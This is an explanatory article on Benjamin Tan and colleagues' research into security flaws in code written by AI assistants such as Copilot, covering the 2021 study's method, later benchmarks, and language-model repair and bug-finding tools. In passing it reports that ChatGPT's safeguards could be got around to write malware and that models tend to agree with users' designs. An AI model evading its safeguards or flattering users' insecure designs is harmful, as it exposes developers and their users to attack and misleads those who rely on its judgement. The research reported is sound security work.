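# Benjamin Tan on the security risks of AI coding assistants

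## Who Benjamin Tan is and how the security of generated code is tested

Benjamin Tan is a computer engineer from New Zealand who works on hardware security, the protection of chips and circuit designs against attackers, at the University of Calgary in Canada. He and four co-authors wrote the first systematic study of how secure a code assistant's output is. A code assistant uses a language model (a model that learns from large amounts of text or code to predict what comes next) to suggest or write code for a developer. In August 2021 they reported that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot completed in their tests contained the security flaw under test. Since then Tan and his co-authors have argued that developers must stay vigilant and should pair assistants with security tools. They have also tested language models for finding and repairing flaws, and have studied hardware design, where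 generated code has its own problems.

Tan earned both his degrees in computer systems engineering at the University of Auckland, receiving his doctorate in 2019. According to InfoconDB's speaker biography, *Benjamin Tan*, his doctorate was on security in heterogeneous multiprocessor systems, which combine processors of different kinds. He worked at New York University's Center for Cybersecurity from 2019 to 2021, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a research assistant professor, before moving to the University of Calgary. His staff profile there, *Peng Seng Benjamin Tan*, now lists him as a tenured associate professor and the leader of a research group on intelligent systems and hardware.

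Tan's work on generated code began with hardware design. In 2020, a year before Copilot appeared, he, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri published DAVE, a system for turning English descriptions into Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Pearce, a fellow New Zealander then at New York University, became lead author of the Copilot study. Karri, a professor there, also joined the study, as did Baleegh Ahmad, a doctoral student, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an assistant professor. *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, the slides for a 2022 talk by Pearce, Tan and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, presents the project's origin as a comic strip in which Pearce takes his suspicions about Copilot to Tan, and Dolan-Gavitt is called next because he knows software security.

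So most of the conclusions that carry Tan's name belong to a team whose members have different specialities, and the fair credit is usually "Tan and co-authors". The collaboration has lasted. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a survey of the hardware side, cites LASHED, a 2025 paper on catching hardware bugs early whose authors include Pearce, Karri and Tan. Work by Tan alone is rarer, but one example is Tan (2022), an overview of the difficulties designers face when they build security features into a chip that nobody can easily change after manufacture.

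### How an assistant of 2021 completed code

GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code, released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021. Copilot ran inside a code editor. As the developer typed, it sent some of the surrounding lines and the cursor's position to a remote server, where a language model generated possible continuations. The editor displayed the highest-scoring one, and the developer could accept it, ignore it or open a window to see more.

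The model descended from Codex, which OpenAI had made by taking GPT-3, a general language model, and training it further on code from GitHub. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pearce and colleagues gave their Black Hat audience a simplified example. After the words `public static void`, which open many definitions in the language Java, the token `main` might have a probability of 92%, `add` 6% and `update` 1%. One token joins the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole completion *t*₁ … *t*ₙ after a prompt *p* is then the product

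P(*t*₁ | *p*) × P(*t*₂ | *p*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *p*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

Copilot's score for each suggestion was some aggregate of these token probabilities, though the study's authors never had a formal definition of it.

No term in the product refers to whether the code is fast, correct or safe. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) notes that the model generates the code that best matches what came before, which need not be the best code by any measure a developer cares about. OpenAI's researchers had found a related effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

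Whether the most likely completion is insecure depends on what programmers usually write in a given situation, so it had to be measured. OpenAI's researchers had looked at only one type of insecure code, bad encryption settings, and had called for a larger study of common flaws. The Copilot paper was a response to that call.

### Weaknesses, and what "vulnerable" means

The five authors chose flaws to test from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of security flaw in software and hardware that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its entries range from the very abstract ("pillars") through "classes" and "bases" to "variants", which concern a particular language or technology. A few lines of code can match several entries at once. The paper gives the example of a fragment of C code that prompts the user for the number of items on a shopping list and reserves memory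 for that many without checking the number. This is improper input validation (CWE-20), more exactly a failure to validate a quantity (CWE-1284), and it may also be a case of reserving too much memory (CWE-789). If the user types −1, the program stores it in a variable that cannot hold negative values, so it wraps around to a huge positive number, which is another flaw (CWE-190).

They looked for flaws mostly with static analysis, which checks code without running it. Their tool was CodeQL, also a GitHub product, which builds a graph of a program's contents and structure and queries it for known bad patterns. One such pattern is text from a web form that ends up inside a database command, where an attacker can use it to insert commands (SQL injection, CWE-89). CodeQL's standard security suite for Python checked 153 properties at the time.

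In the Copilot study, a program is vulnerable if it definitively contains code with the characteristics of the CWE entry under test. This is a lower bar than in MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which defines a vulnerability as a flaw that somebody can exploit to do harm, and a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The Black Hat slides include the caveat "Vulnerable != Exploitable". To tell whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, one has to know who the attacker is and which inputs they control, which a twenty-line fragment rarely reveals.

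Functional correctness, whether code does what it is meant to do, is separate from both. A login page can work for every honest user and still let an attacker in. The study did not assess correctness: if a prompt asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code to update one, the researchers still checked it only for SQL injection. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) criticizes this kind of testing because code that does nothing useful can pass every security test. The criticism matters most for methods that try to make models safer, since they can raise their security scores by making the output worthless. In a study that only counts flaws, useless but harmless completions would tend to make the assistant look safer than it is for someone who needs working code.

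### The test, step by step

Pearce and colleagues tested each weakness in the same way.

1. They wrote a scenario, a short unfinished program in Python, C or Verilog. It contained no weakness at the outset, but a naive completion that did the job could introduce one. Where they could, they adapted examples from CodeQL's documentation or from MITRE's catalogue, and otherwise they made up their own.
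2. They asked Copilot for 25 completions at the point where the code broke off, and joined each one to the original fragment.
3. They threw out duplicates and programs that would not compile, after a script had repaired trivial faults such as a missing brace. The programs left over were the "valid" ones.
4. They checked each valid program for the chosen weakness and no other, with CodeQL if it could detect that weakness and by hand if it could not.
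5. They recorded how many valid programs were vulnerable, and whether the top suggestion was among them. They gave the top suggestion its own column because a novice is likely to accept whatever the assistant offers first.

Tan and his co-authors used 89 scenarios. Of these, 54 covered 18 of the weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous, with three scenarios for each. The researchers left out the other seven weaknesses, mostly because those can't be judged from a single source file. Another 17 scenarios varied the prompt for one SQL injection task, and 18 dealt with hardware. If every request had produced 25 usable programs, there would have been 2,225, but there were 1,689. CodeQL assessed the programs in 57 scenarios, by a count of the paper's tables, and the researchers assessed those in the other 32 themselves, including all the hardware ones.

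When in doubt, the researchers marked a program as safe. Copilot sometimes built a database command in a dangerous way but stopped before the line that would send it to the database, and they counted that as not vulnerable. They also assumed that any function Copilot called without defining was harmless. One scenario asks for a web page that greets a visitor by the name in the page's address. Copilot's top suggestion passed the name to a template, which might have neutralised any malicious code in the name, so they marked it safe. The third suggestion put the name straight into the page, so they marked it vulnerable.

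These rules lower the count, as does checking for one weakness at a time, since a badly written login function can easily have two. The choice of scenarios raises it, because insecure completions come easily in all of them, unlike in ordinary programming as a whole. The 40% is therefore a rate for those scenarios, not the share of all Copilot code that was insecure. Tan and his co-authors said that their scenarios were artificial and that real projects are longer and messier. *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats the caveat but recommends the method for testing other models.

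The samples were also small, because the researchers had to request completions by hand. In one scenario, 9 of 19 valid programs (47%) were vulnerable. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 27% to 68%, and even that assumes the suggestions were drawn independently, which isn't true of a set without duplicates. Rates for single scenarios are therefore rough and less reliable than the totals. No one can rerun the experiment exactly, since GitHub could change the model on its servers at any time, so the researchers archived every completion. They also published their scenarios and test code as the *Copilot CWE Scenarios Dataset* (2021).

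CodeQL itself also makes errors. The authors knew it had trouble working out the sizes of memory buffers, and they allowed that it might have marked some safe programs as vulnerable, though they spot-checked its results. Researchers still use it in much the same way. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) relies on 41 CodeQL rules and calls the resulting score a proxy. It adds a hand inspection of 40 outputs and a benchmark that also uses a second analyzer.

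*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) provides harsher evidence by comparing static analyzers' warnings with the security verdicts of two benchmarks. On the first, 62.0–87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test, but the analyzers flagged only 4.2–5.6%. On the second, they flagged 75.5–89.6% of working programs, secure and insecure alike, so the warnings were almost useless for telling the two apart. I would not apply these figures to the Copilot study, though.

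"Asleep at the Keyboard?" used CodeQL to look for one known weakness at a time, and 28 of its 54 scenarios based on MITRE's list came from CodeQL's own examples. These are about the most favourable conditions the tool could have.

### Three random floats

One of those 28 scenarios shows that vulnerable code can be far from exploitable. It concerns out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. MITRE ranked this weakness first in 2021 because attackers can sometimes use it to run their own code.

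The prompt is a few lines of C that create three random numbers, the first with `float a = (float)rand();`, and end with a comment asking to convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved a buffer of 32 characters for each number (`char s1[32]`) and printed the number into it with `sprintf(s1, "%f", a)`. The function `sprintf` doesn't check whether the text fits, and a printed float can need 48 characters, according to the paper. CodeQL marked the program as vulnerable.

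The 48 is right for floats in general. The largest float is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which has 39 digits before the decimal point. The point and six decimals add seven characters, a minus sign adds one, and C needs one more to mark the end of the text.

But these floats come from `rand()`, which cannot return anything near 10³⁸. In the GNU C library, a standard set of functions for C programs, its maximum is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, according to the library's manual. In other libraries, the maximum may be as low as 32,767. The result is never negative, and `%f` prints six decimals by default, as GNU also documents.

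| Value printed | Digits before the point | Point and decimals | Sign | End marker | Characters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest negative float | 39 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| Largest `rand()` value, GNU library | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Largest `rand()` value, smallest range | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The text takes at most 17 characters, or 18 with the end marker, and the buffer holds 32. A positive number would have to reach about 10²⁴ to overflow it. The program as written never writes out of bounds, and an attacker has no input that could make it do so.

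CodeQL's warning is still understandable. GitHub's documentation page for the rule, *Potentially overrunning write with float to string conversion*, warns of an overflow "if extreme inputs are given" and rates the rule's precision as only medium. The code is also fragile, because the same three buffers could overflow if a later developer replaced `rand()` with a number that a user supplies. The warning could be considered a fair one about a bad habit, or a false alarm of the kind the authors allowed for. False alarm seems the better description, because they required that a program *definitively* contain the weakness.

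By contrast, an attacker can exploit the web page that pastes a visitor's name into its text just by getting someone to follow a link with malicious code in place of the name. Each of the two programs adds one to the study's total.

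## The 2021 Copilot study and the advice to stay vigilant

Across all 89 scenarios, Pearce and colleagues counted 685 vulnerable programs out of 1,689, or 40.6% (the paper gives 40.73%, a small error). A novice who always accepted the first suggestion would have done about the same, because 35 of the 89 top suggestions, or 39.3%, were vulnerable.

| Scenarios | Number | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable top suggestions |
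|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software weaknesses, in C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50.3%) | 13 |
| Software weaknesses, in Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38.4%) | 11 |
| Variations on one SQL task | 17 | 407 | 152 (37.3%) | 4 |
| Hardware, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28.3%) | 7 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (40.6%) | 35 (39.3%) |

In the first two rows, which cover the weaknesses on MITRE's list, 477 of 1,084 programs (44.0%) were vulnerable. The rate varied widely among these weaknesses.

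Copilot did worst with null pointers. A C program reserves memory by calling `malloc`, which returns an empty address (NULL) if no memory is available, and the flaw is to go on without checking for that. In the paper's three scenarios combined, 58 of 66 programs (88%) had this flaw. Command injection, where a program pastes a user's text into a command for the operating system, was nearly as common, at 55 of 66 (83%). Of the programs that stored passwords, 40 of 61 (66%) protected them badly, often with MD5, a scrambling method experts abandoned long ago. Only 12 of 63 programs (19%) were open to cross-site scripting, the flaw in the web page that greets visitors by name, and 12 of 50 (24%) set file permissions badly.

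The gap between C and Python is less meaningful than it looks. A slide from the team's Black Hat talk rightly puts a question mark after "C is harder to write securely than Python". All three null-pointer scenarios were in C. Without them, C's vulnerability rate falls to 200 of 447 (44.7%), about six points above Python's, and nobody had matched the tasks in the two languages for difficulty. A missing NULL check is also one of the milder flaws in the set, since it usually just crashes the program on the rare occasions when memory runs out.

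A high score from Copilot did not mean the code was safe. In one null-pointer scenario, the top suggestion scored 0.96 out of 1, but all 24 valid programs were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues suspected that Copilot repeated the most common bugs in public code, including practices that were good when the code was written but no longer are, such as using MD5. They also wondered whether some errors came from predicting code piece by piece. For example, Copilot had trouble keeping track of memory that the program had already released. In two simple scenarios of this kind, 8 of 49 programs were vulnerable. In a third, where the existing code sometimes released the memory early and Copilot had to write the cleanup at the end, 9 of 12 programs were vulnerable.

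### What the surrounding code does

The most useful part of the study for anyone with an existing codebase is the set of 17 variations on one task. The prompt was part of a small web application in Python. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions in a database and returns how many it removed. The flaw under test was SQL injection. The researchers made one change at a time and left everything else alone. These are eight of the versions:

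| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| An unsafe database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| "in a secure manner" added to the request | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| A comment that an SQL injection flaw is fixed | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, of a popular library | 4 of 25 | 16% |
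| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |

The samples are small, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. Compared with the baseline, that probability is about five in a million for the unsafe example, about 3% for the safe example, and about 36% for "in a secure manner". These figures are only a guide because the suggestions were not independent.

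The baseline's low rate of vulnerable programs was probably also due to luck. Excluding the two versions with an added function, the 14 remaining variations produced 129 vulnerable programs out of 346, or 37%, and 11 of them had more vulnerable programs than the baseline. The safe example's zero is much harder to attribute to chance when compared with 37% than with the baseline. The result for "in a secure manner" was about average, so the phrase neither helped nor clearly hurt. One or two odd results should be expected when testing 16 changes, which may explain the results for the two author names.

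Small changes in wording could still change the top suggestion, which the developer saw first. The baseline's top suggestion was safe, but when the researchers replaced "remove" with "delete" in the comment, the new top suggestion was vulnerable. In all, 4 of the 17 top suggestions were vulnerable, which is 23.5% (the paper prints 25.53%).

A good example in the prompt seems to help only with the same kind of problem. In another scenario, Copilot had to write code that checked whether a user was a moderator, and 11 of 22 programs contained a password or other secret written into the code. When the prompt already loaded its database password from outside the program, as is good practice, only 1 of 22 did. The same change to the SQL prompt did not reduce SQL injection, which appeared in 8 of 25 programs.

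For a company, this means that old flaws can multiply. If a project's database code is already unsafe, an assistant that imitates its surroundings will tend to write more unsafe code, so it helps to repair the old code first, or at least to keep a safe example in view. Staff at Snyk, which sells security tools, later saw the same effect when the flawed file was only open in a neighbouring tab. TechTarget reported that Copilot first gave them good SQL code, then copied the flaw after they put a vulnerable snippet in the other file. This is a single demonstration by a company with a commercial interest, but it agrees with the experiment. However, both concern one weakness and early versions of one product, and neither shows how strong the effect is in a large project with both good and bad examples.

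### "Copilot should remain a Co-pilot"

Based on their results, Pearce and colleagues recommended that developers stay "awake" when they use Copilot, and that Copilot ideally work alongside security tools "during both training and generation". This could mean keeping insecure code out of the training data and scanning each suggestion before the developer accepts it, but the paper gives no design for either and leaves training methods to future research.

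The experiment didn't test either recommendation. No developers took part, so it can't show how many of the 685 vulnerable programs an alert developer would have caught. The advice wasn't new either, since Copilot's documentation already told users to combine the tool with testing, security tools and their own judgment. The study contributed a rough measure of how often Copilot's code was vulnerable, which was about 40% of the time. At that rate, a developer who accepts suggestions in security-sensitive code without reading them will introduce a flaw before long.

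Tan and Pearce repeated the advice at the Black Hat conference on 10 August 2022 as "Copilot should remain a Co-pilot". The talk covered Copilot's successes more fully. According to the slides by Pearce and colleagues, Copilot was generally good at permissions and authorization, at basic web tasks such as logging in and out, and at defending against cross-site scripting. The slides also listed "(some) file uploads". The qualifier is needed because 2 of 23 programs were vulnerable in the scenario for saving image files, but 14 of 16 were vulnerable in the one for accepting only PDFs.

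The slides also included a question for employers: "How much do you trust your devs (and processes) currently?" Copilot had learned its bugs from human code, and according to a press figure in the slides, its suggestions already made up over 30% of new code in languages such as Java and Python. Reviewing and testing all code gives a firm some protection whoever wrote it, and firms that didn't do so were already exposed before Copilot arrived.

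Some publicity for the study went further than the evidence. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CCS researchers find Github CoPilot generates vulnerable code 40% of the time* (2021) states that the flaws "could be exploited by an attacker", though nobody had tested this. Dolan-Gavitt was more careful, calling the 40% "a little bit higher than I would have expected" in NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans*. He worried most about programmers who pay no attention to security. He said in NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* that the assistant could reinforce their habits and have "a multiplication effect".

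Tan's own best-known remarks to the press are about a different risk, the misuse of ChatGPT. In December 2022, he warned in CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* that people could get around some of its safeguards.

### Worse than a human?

The study's obvious gap is that no humans wrote code for the same scenarios. If 40% of programmers' code would also have been vulnerable, Copilot made coding faster without making each line riskier. Pearce more or less conceded this when he told CyberScoop that Copilot's code was probably no worse than a first-year software engineering intern's. But companies check what interns write, so his comparison supports the advice to review Copilot's code as much as it defends Copilot.

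A better test is whether people write less secure code with an assistant than without one. Researchers at Stanford University gave two groups of developers six tasks in languages including Python, JavaScript and C, and let only one group use OpenAI's Codex. According to ITPro's *Developers more likely to introduce security vulnerabilities in code*, the group with the assistant was more likely to introduce vulnerabilities in most of the tasks. In one encryption task, 67% of that group wrote correct and secure code, compared with 79% of the group without the assistant. The study supports the call for vigilance more directly than the Copilot study does, because the developers could have rejected the bad suggestions. But the 12-point gap comes from one of the tasks that worried the researchers most, so it is a poor estimate of the average effect.

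The other remaining objection is that the scenarios were artificial. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined code from real projects and warned that insecure generated code is often merged into a codebase. Developers in such projects have already had the chance to reject the code.

*Communications of the ACM* reprinted the Copilot study in 2025 with both recommendations unchanged. In this shorter version, Pearce and colleagues add the claim that every scenario produced vulnerable code at least once, but their own tables contradict it. In one Python scenario about redirecting web requests only for a permitted domain, none of the 18 valid programs was vulnerable. The security researcher Thorsten Holz also called for manual oversight, along with static analysis and fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected input to see whether it fails),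 in the accompanying commentary, *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*. By then, according to GitHub, more than a million developers had activated Copilot.

### Whether the advice holds in 2026

Models now write far better code than Copilot did in 2021, but is it safe enough to accept unread? In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks. Some tasks involved writing short pieces of code, and others involved working in a real open-source project at a point where it had once had a vulnerability. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83–95% of the tasks correctly, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation. But only 24–36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

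Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for the test but said it had no part in the design or the conclusions. The test's figures can't be compared with the 40% from 2021, because Tan and his co-authors never checked whether the code worked. Kabanov's tasks each contained a trap, as the 2021 scenarios did, so neither test shows how often the assistants write insecure code in ordinary programming.

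Kabanov also tried several remedies, and the results bear closely on the 2021 advice.

- Telling the model to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the project tasks. "In a secure manner" had been no use in 2021 either.
- Asking the model to reason harder did not improve security, and halved the number of working solutions.
- Making the model first write a threat model, an account of how somebody might attack the program, raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%.
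- Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, at four to five times the computing cost of simply generating the code.

In several cases a model's planning notes included the right defence, but the code it then wrote was still vulnerable. So missing knowledge no longer explains all the flaws, as it seemed to explain the MD5 passwords of 2021. This favours checking the finished code over asking the model how to prevent the flaw. It also supports the recommendation to build security checks into code generation, although about half the answers still failed with every check in place.

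Veracode, another company that sells code-security tools, has tested over 100 models in a series of reports. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that the models passed an average of 56% of its security tests in 2026, up from 55% a year earlier. The implied failure rate of 44% equals Copilot's on software weaknesses in 2021, but the tasks differ, so the two rates aren't comparable. An average over so many models is also a poor guide to the best ones. GPT-5.5 led the summer ranking with 68%. In October, Claude and GPT-6 came out on top, and progress was slow, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

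GPT-5.5 was also in Kabanov's test, where at most 36% of any model's answers were both working and secure. A model's security score therefore depends heavily on the tasks and on whether the code also has to work, so a developer can't use a single percentage to decide how far to trust an assistant. Still, neither test gives developers a reason to stop checking the code.

It is less certain whether people can do the checking. A Copilot user in 2021 looked at a few lines at a time. Trent estimates that AI tools now write roughly half of the code that many organizations commit. A third of security chiefs still rely on manual review before launch, according to *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026), which draws on Salt Security, also a vendor.

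A simple calculation shows the difficulty. The number of flaws that reach users is roughly

amount of code × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws that reviewers miss.

Suppose a firm's output doubles and its flaw rate improves only as much as the average failure rate in Veracode's tests did, from 45% to 44%. To keep the number of flaws that get past review constant, reviewers would have to miss about half as large a share as before while reading twice as much code. They seem unlikely to manage that by paying closer attention. Either the models must write much safer code or automatic checks must take over much of the reviewing, and those checks also have limits.

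Official advice has moved towards matching human oversight to risk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026), published in October, covers building software by giving an AI tool instructions in plain language. It keeps the 2021 principle that the user is responsible for directing the work and validating the results, but it recommends less review for an internal prototype that touches no sensitive data than for a login system that handles secrets or personal information. The guidance also warns that models tend to agree with their users, so a model's approval of a design does not prove that the design is secure.

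This rule is more workable than constant vigilance, but it assumes that someone involved can recognise a risk. The centre notes that these tools let people with little programming experience build whole projects, and that secure code still takes technical expertise. Such users may not know that a password function is using MD5, however vigilant they are.

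## Using language models to find and repair flaws

Within months of the Copilot study, Tan and four co-authors tested whether language models could remove flaws as well as write them. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021), first posted that December, they gave seven models flawed code and asked for a better version. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained the models for this task. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's Codex, two came from the company AI21, and one was an open-source model called PolyCoder. The team trained the seventh and smallest itself, on 17 gigabytes of C and C++ code. The team left out Copilot because it offered no practical way to request thousands of completions.

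### How the repair test worked

1. A security tool reports a flaw. For short programs this was CodeQL. For real projects it was a sanitizer, which adds checks to a program so that it stops and reports an error when it misuses memory.
2. A script turns the report and the surrounding code into a prompt. It either deletes the flawed lines or keeps them as a comment marked "BUG", in some versions with the tool's message, and then adds a word such as "FIXED".
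3. The model continues the text, and the script puts the result where the flawed code was.
4. If the new program compiles, it goes through a security test, which repeats the original check, and functional tests, which check that the program still does its job. A patch has to pass both.

The researchers requested many patches for each flaw and counted it as repaired if any patch from any model passed. These are the results for software (the team also tried two small Verilog designs):

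| Flawed programs | Number | Patches requested | Patches that passed both tests | Repaired at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Codex, with two types of flaw | 117 | 58,500 | 3,688 (6.3%) | Both types |
| Written by hand, each with a different flaw | 7 | 10,000 | 2,796 (28.0%) | 7 of 7 |
| Historical flaws in real projects | 12 | 19,600 | 982 (5.0%) | 8 of 12 |

The models were sometimes better at writing good code from scratch than at repairing bad code. When Codex wrote a database function that could contain SQL injection, 468 of 500 programs were working and safe. When the prompt showed it a flawed version to fix, only 3,197 of 10,796 compiling programs were both working and safe. Unsafe examples in the prompt had also misled Copilot, and a repair prompt that quotes the flawed code includes such an example.

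But deleting the flawed code also removes information. One handmade program was a version of the page that greets a visitor by name. With the flawed line gone, nothing in the prompt showed that the greeting had to be in paragraph tags, and none of the 50 programs from the newest Codex model, code-davinci-002, passed. When the prompt included the flawed line and the tool's message, 44 of 50 passed. For a program that redirects web requests, the same model did far better without help (43 of 50) than with it (4 of 50). On average, the most detailed prompts worked best on the handmade programs, with 52.5% of compiling patches passing, against 40.2% when the prompt gave no help.

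Some of the failed greeting pages were safe but had the wrong format, so only the functional tests could reject them.

### A patch can pass both tests and still be wrong

The 12 historical flaws came from three C projects: Libtiff and Libjpeg-turbo, which handle images, and Libxml2, which reads XML files. Some of the source files had over 15,000 lines, and the models could take in at most 4,096 tokens, so a script cut each file down to the part around the flaw. The researchers also told the models where to make the change, which they knew from the developers' fixes.

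One flaw was in Libtiff's `tiffcrop`, a program for cutting up images. Some image files store each colour component, or plane, separately. The program read the planes with the loop `for (s = 0; s < spp; s++)`, where `spp` is the number of planes, and put each one in the next slot of an array. The array had only `MAX_SAMPLES` slots, so the program ran past the end of it if a file had more planes than that. The developers fixed this by making the loop continue only while `s < spp && s < MAX_SAMPLES`. One of the Codex models, code-davinci-001, wrote an equivalent fix.

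Six models wrote patches for this flaw that passed both tests. The researchers read the passing patch that each model had scored highest and judged four of the six unreasonable. One of the four came from code-davinci-002, even though 20 of the 21 compiling patches it wrote with one style of prompt had passed.

For example, suppose a model had added `s < MAX_SAMPLES` but dropped `s < spp`. The malicious file could no longer push the program past the end of the array, so the patch would pass the security test. But given an ordinary image with three planes, the program would try to read planes that don't exist. The functional tests would catch this only if they included an image with separate planes. In the talk slides *Bugs Begin, Bugs Begone*, Pearce (2023) gives a real example, a Codex patch that added the missing bounds check but also changed which variable the code referred to.

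Both tests are needed, but even together they check only a sample of the program's behavior. The security test replays one input that used to crash the program, and the functional tests cover only what the project's developers thought to test. This problem predates language models. Pearce and colleagues point out that the creators of GenProg, an earlier repair program, claimed it had fixed 55 bugs, but only two of the patches proved correct under stricter testing.

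The researchers inspected 38 high-scoring patches that had passed both tests and found 14 that were reasonable or equivalent to the developers' own, by a count of the paper's table. For two of the eight "repaired" flaws, every patch they inspected was bad. Pearce therefore lowered the number of repaired flaws to 6 of 12 and warned that "success" does not mean "fixed". ExtractFix, an older repair tool that uses no language model, had repaired 10 of the 12, as judged by tests.

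The models did best when a short, local change was enough, and had trouble when they had to add much new code. The authors were surprised by how well models with no special training did, but concluded that "the state of the art is not yet enough" for the approach to be of real value in a repair system.

### Explaining unfamiliar code

Repairing a program is easier for someone who understands it, but security analysts often lack the original source code. They then have to work out what the finished program does, which is called reverse engineering. In *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022) tested code-davinci-001 on 19 C programs, five of them real malware. To make the task realistic, they replaced the names in some programs with random letters. They also compiled programs into machine code and used Ghidra, a tool from the US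 National Security Agency, to turn them back into C that is much harder to read.

In an informal trial, the researchers asked the model about a program that waited for network messages and deleted files on command. Even with the names in the code scrambled, the model correctly gave the program's purpose, the format of its messages and the port it listened on. After compilation had removed the names, the model made up a port number. It described another program, a PID controller (a common method for keeping a machine at a set value), as code for printing the values of a cubic polynomial. But when the researchers asked whether it was true or false that the same code implemented a PID controller, the model answered "True".

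The researchers then asked the model 136,260 questions, most of them true or false, and it got 72,754 right, or 53.4%. They called this "a narrow majority", but the total includes 51,840 questions about a single program that they had used to find the best settings. On the main true/false test, the model got 49.7% of 50,400 questions right, and on the real malware it got 47.1%. Always answering "True" would have scored 50%, since each question came in a positive and a negative version. The model did better on some topics, such as whether a program used a network. The paper concludes that such models are promising but "not yet ready for zero-shot reverse engineering".

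No single later figure measures how far this has changed. In *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) also call the approach promising, but they found that the studies they surveyed differed in their tasks, targets and evaluation methods.

### Finding suspicious lines with FLAG

Most lines in a program are correct, so a model's predictions of likely code might differ from the programmer's code mainly where the programmer made a mistake. In *FLAG*, Ahmad, Tan and colleagues (2023) built a bug finder on this idea. It hides one line at a time, gives a model up to 50 preceding lines (and in one version up to 50 following lines), and has the model write the missing line.

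FLAG then counts the single-character changes needed to turn one line into the other, a measure known as Levenshtein distance. If *d* is this distance and *c* is the number of lines since the last comment, FLAG marks a line when

*d* > 0 and (*d* ≤ 20 or 0 < *c* < 10).

A distance of zero means that the model wrote the same line, so FLAG reports nothing. FLAG uses the upper limit because a buggy line usually looks much like the correct one, but relaxes it near a comment, where the model has more information about what the code is for. A final filter removes some likely false alarms, such as lines that differ only in spacing.

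One test program contained a function that should return a value from an array, or −1 if the index is out of bounds. The programmer had written `if(index < size) {`, which allows negative indexes. The model wrote `if (index >= 0 && index < size) {`. The distance between the two lines is 15, so FLAG marked the programmer's line, which did contain the flaw. It also marked a harmless closing brace in the same file, because the model had written `} else {` there.

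FLAG can mark a flawed line even when the model hasn't detected the flaw. For a web page that greeted the user unsafely, the model suggested a different way of joining the name to the greeting, which was just as unsafe. FLAG's basic rule still marked the original line, but the final filter removed the mark because the model had low confidence in its suggestion.

In tests on 121 known defects in C, Python and Verilog, 35 of them security flaws, FLAG found 101. That total combines four runs, which used two OpenAI models in two ways each. The best single run found 90 defects and wrongly marked 18.1% of all lines, while the most conservative found 76 and wrongly marked 12.1%. (The abstract gives the range as 12–17%.) To have a chance of finding all 101, a reviewer would have to read every line marked in at least one of the four runs, which is more lines than any single run marked.

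FLAG also did worse on realistic code. It found all 12 security flaws in Python files that averaged 17 lines, but no run found more than four of the eight historical flaws in real C projects.

False alarms are a problem because bugs are rare. Ahmad and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines of industrial code. On average, a run found 80 of the 121 defects and wrongly marked 15.4% of lines. If those rates held in ordinary code, a reviewer would read about 154 harmless lines in every 1,000. There would be roughly nine false alarms for each bug found at 25 bugs per 1,000 lines, and more than 450 at 0.5 bugs per 1,000.

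The reviewer would still read far less than the whole file, but would miss about a third of the bugs and might well stop taking the marks seriously. Scanning was also slow, taking about an hour for a file of several thousand lines. The authors called FLAG "promising for bug detection as LLMs improve", so all three studies found the approach promising but unreliable.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

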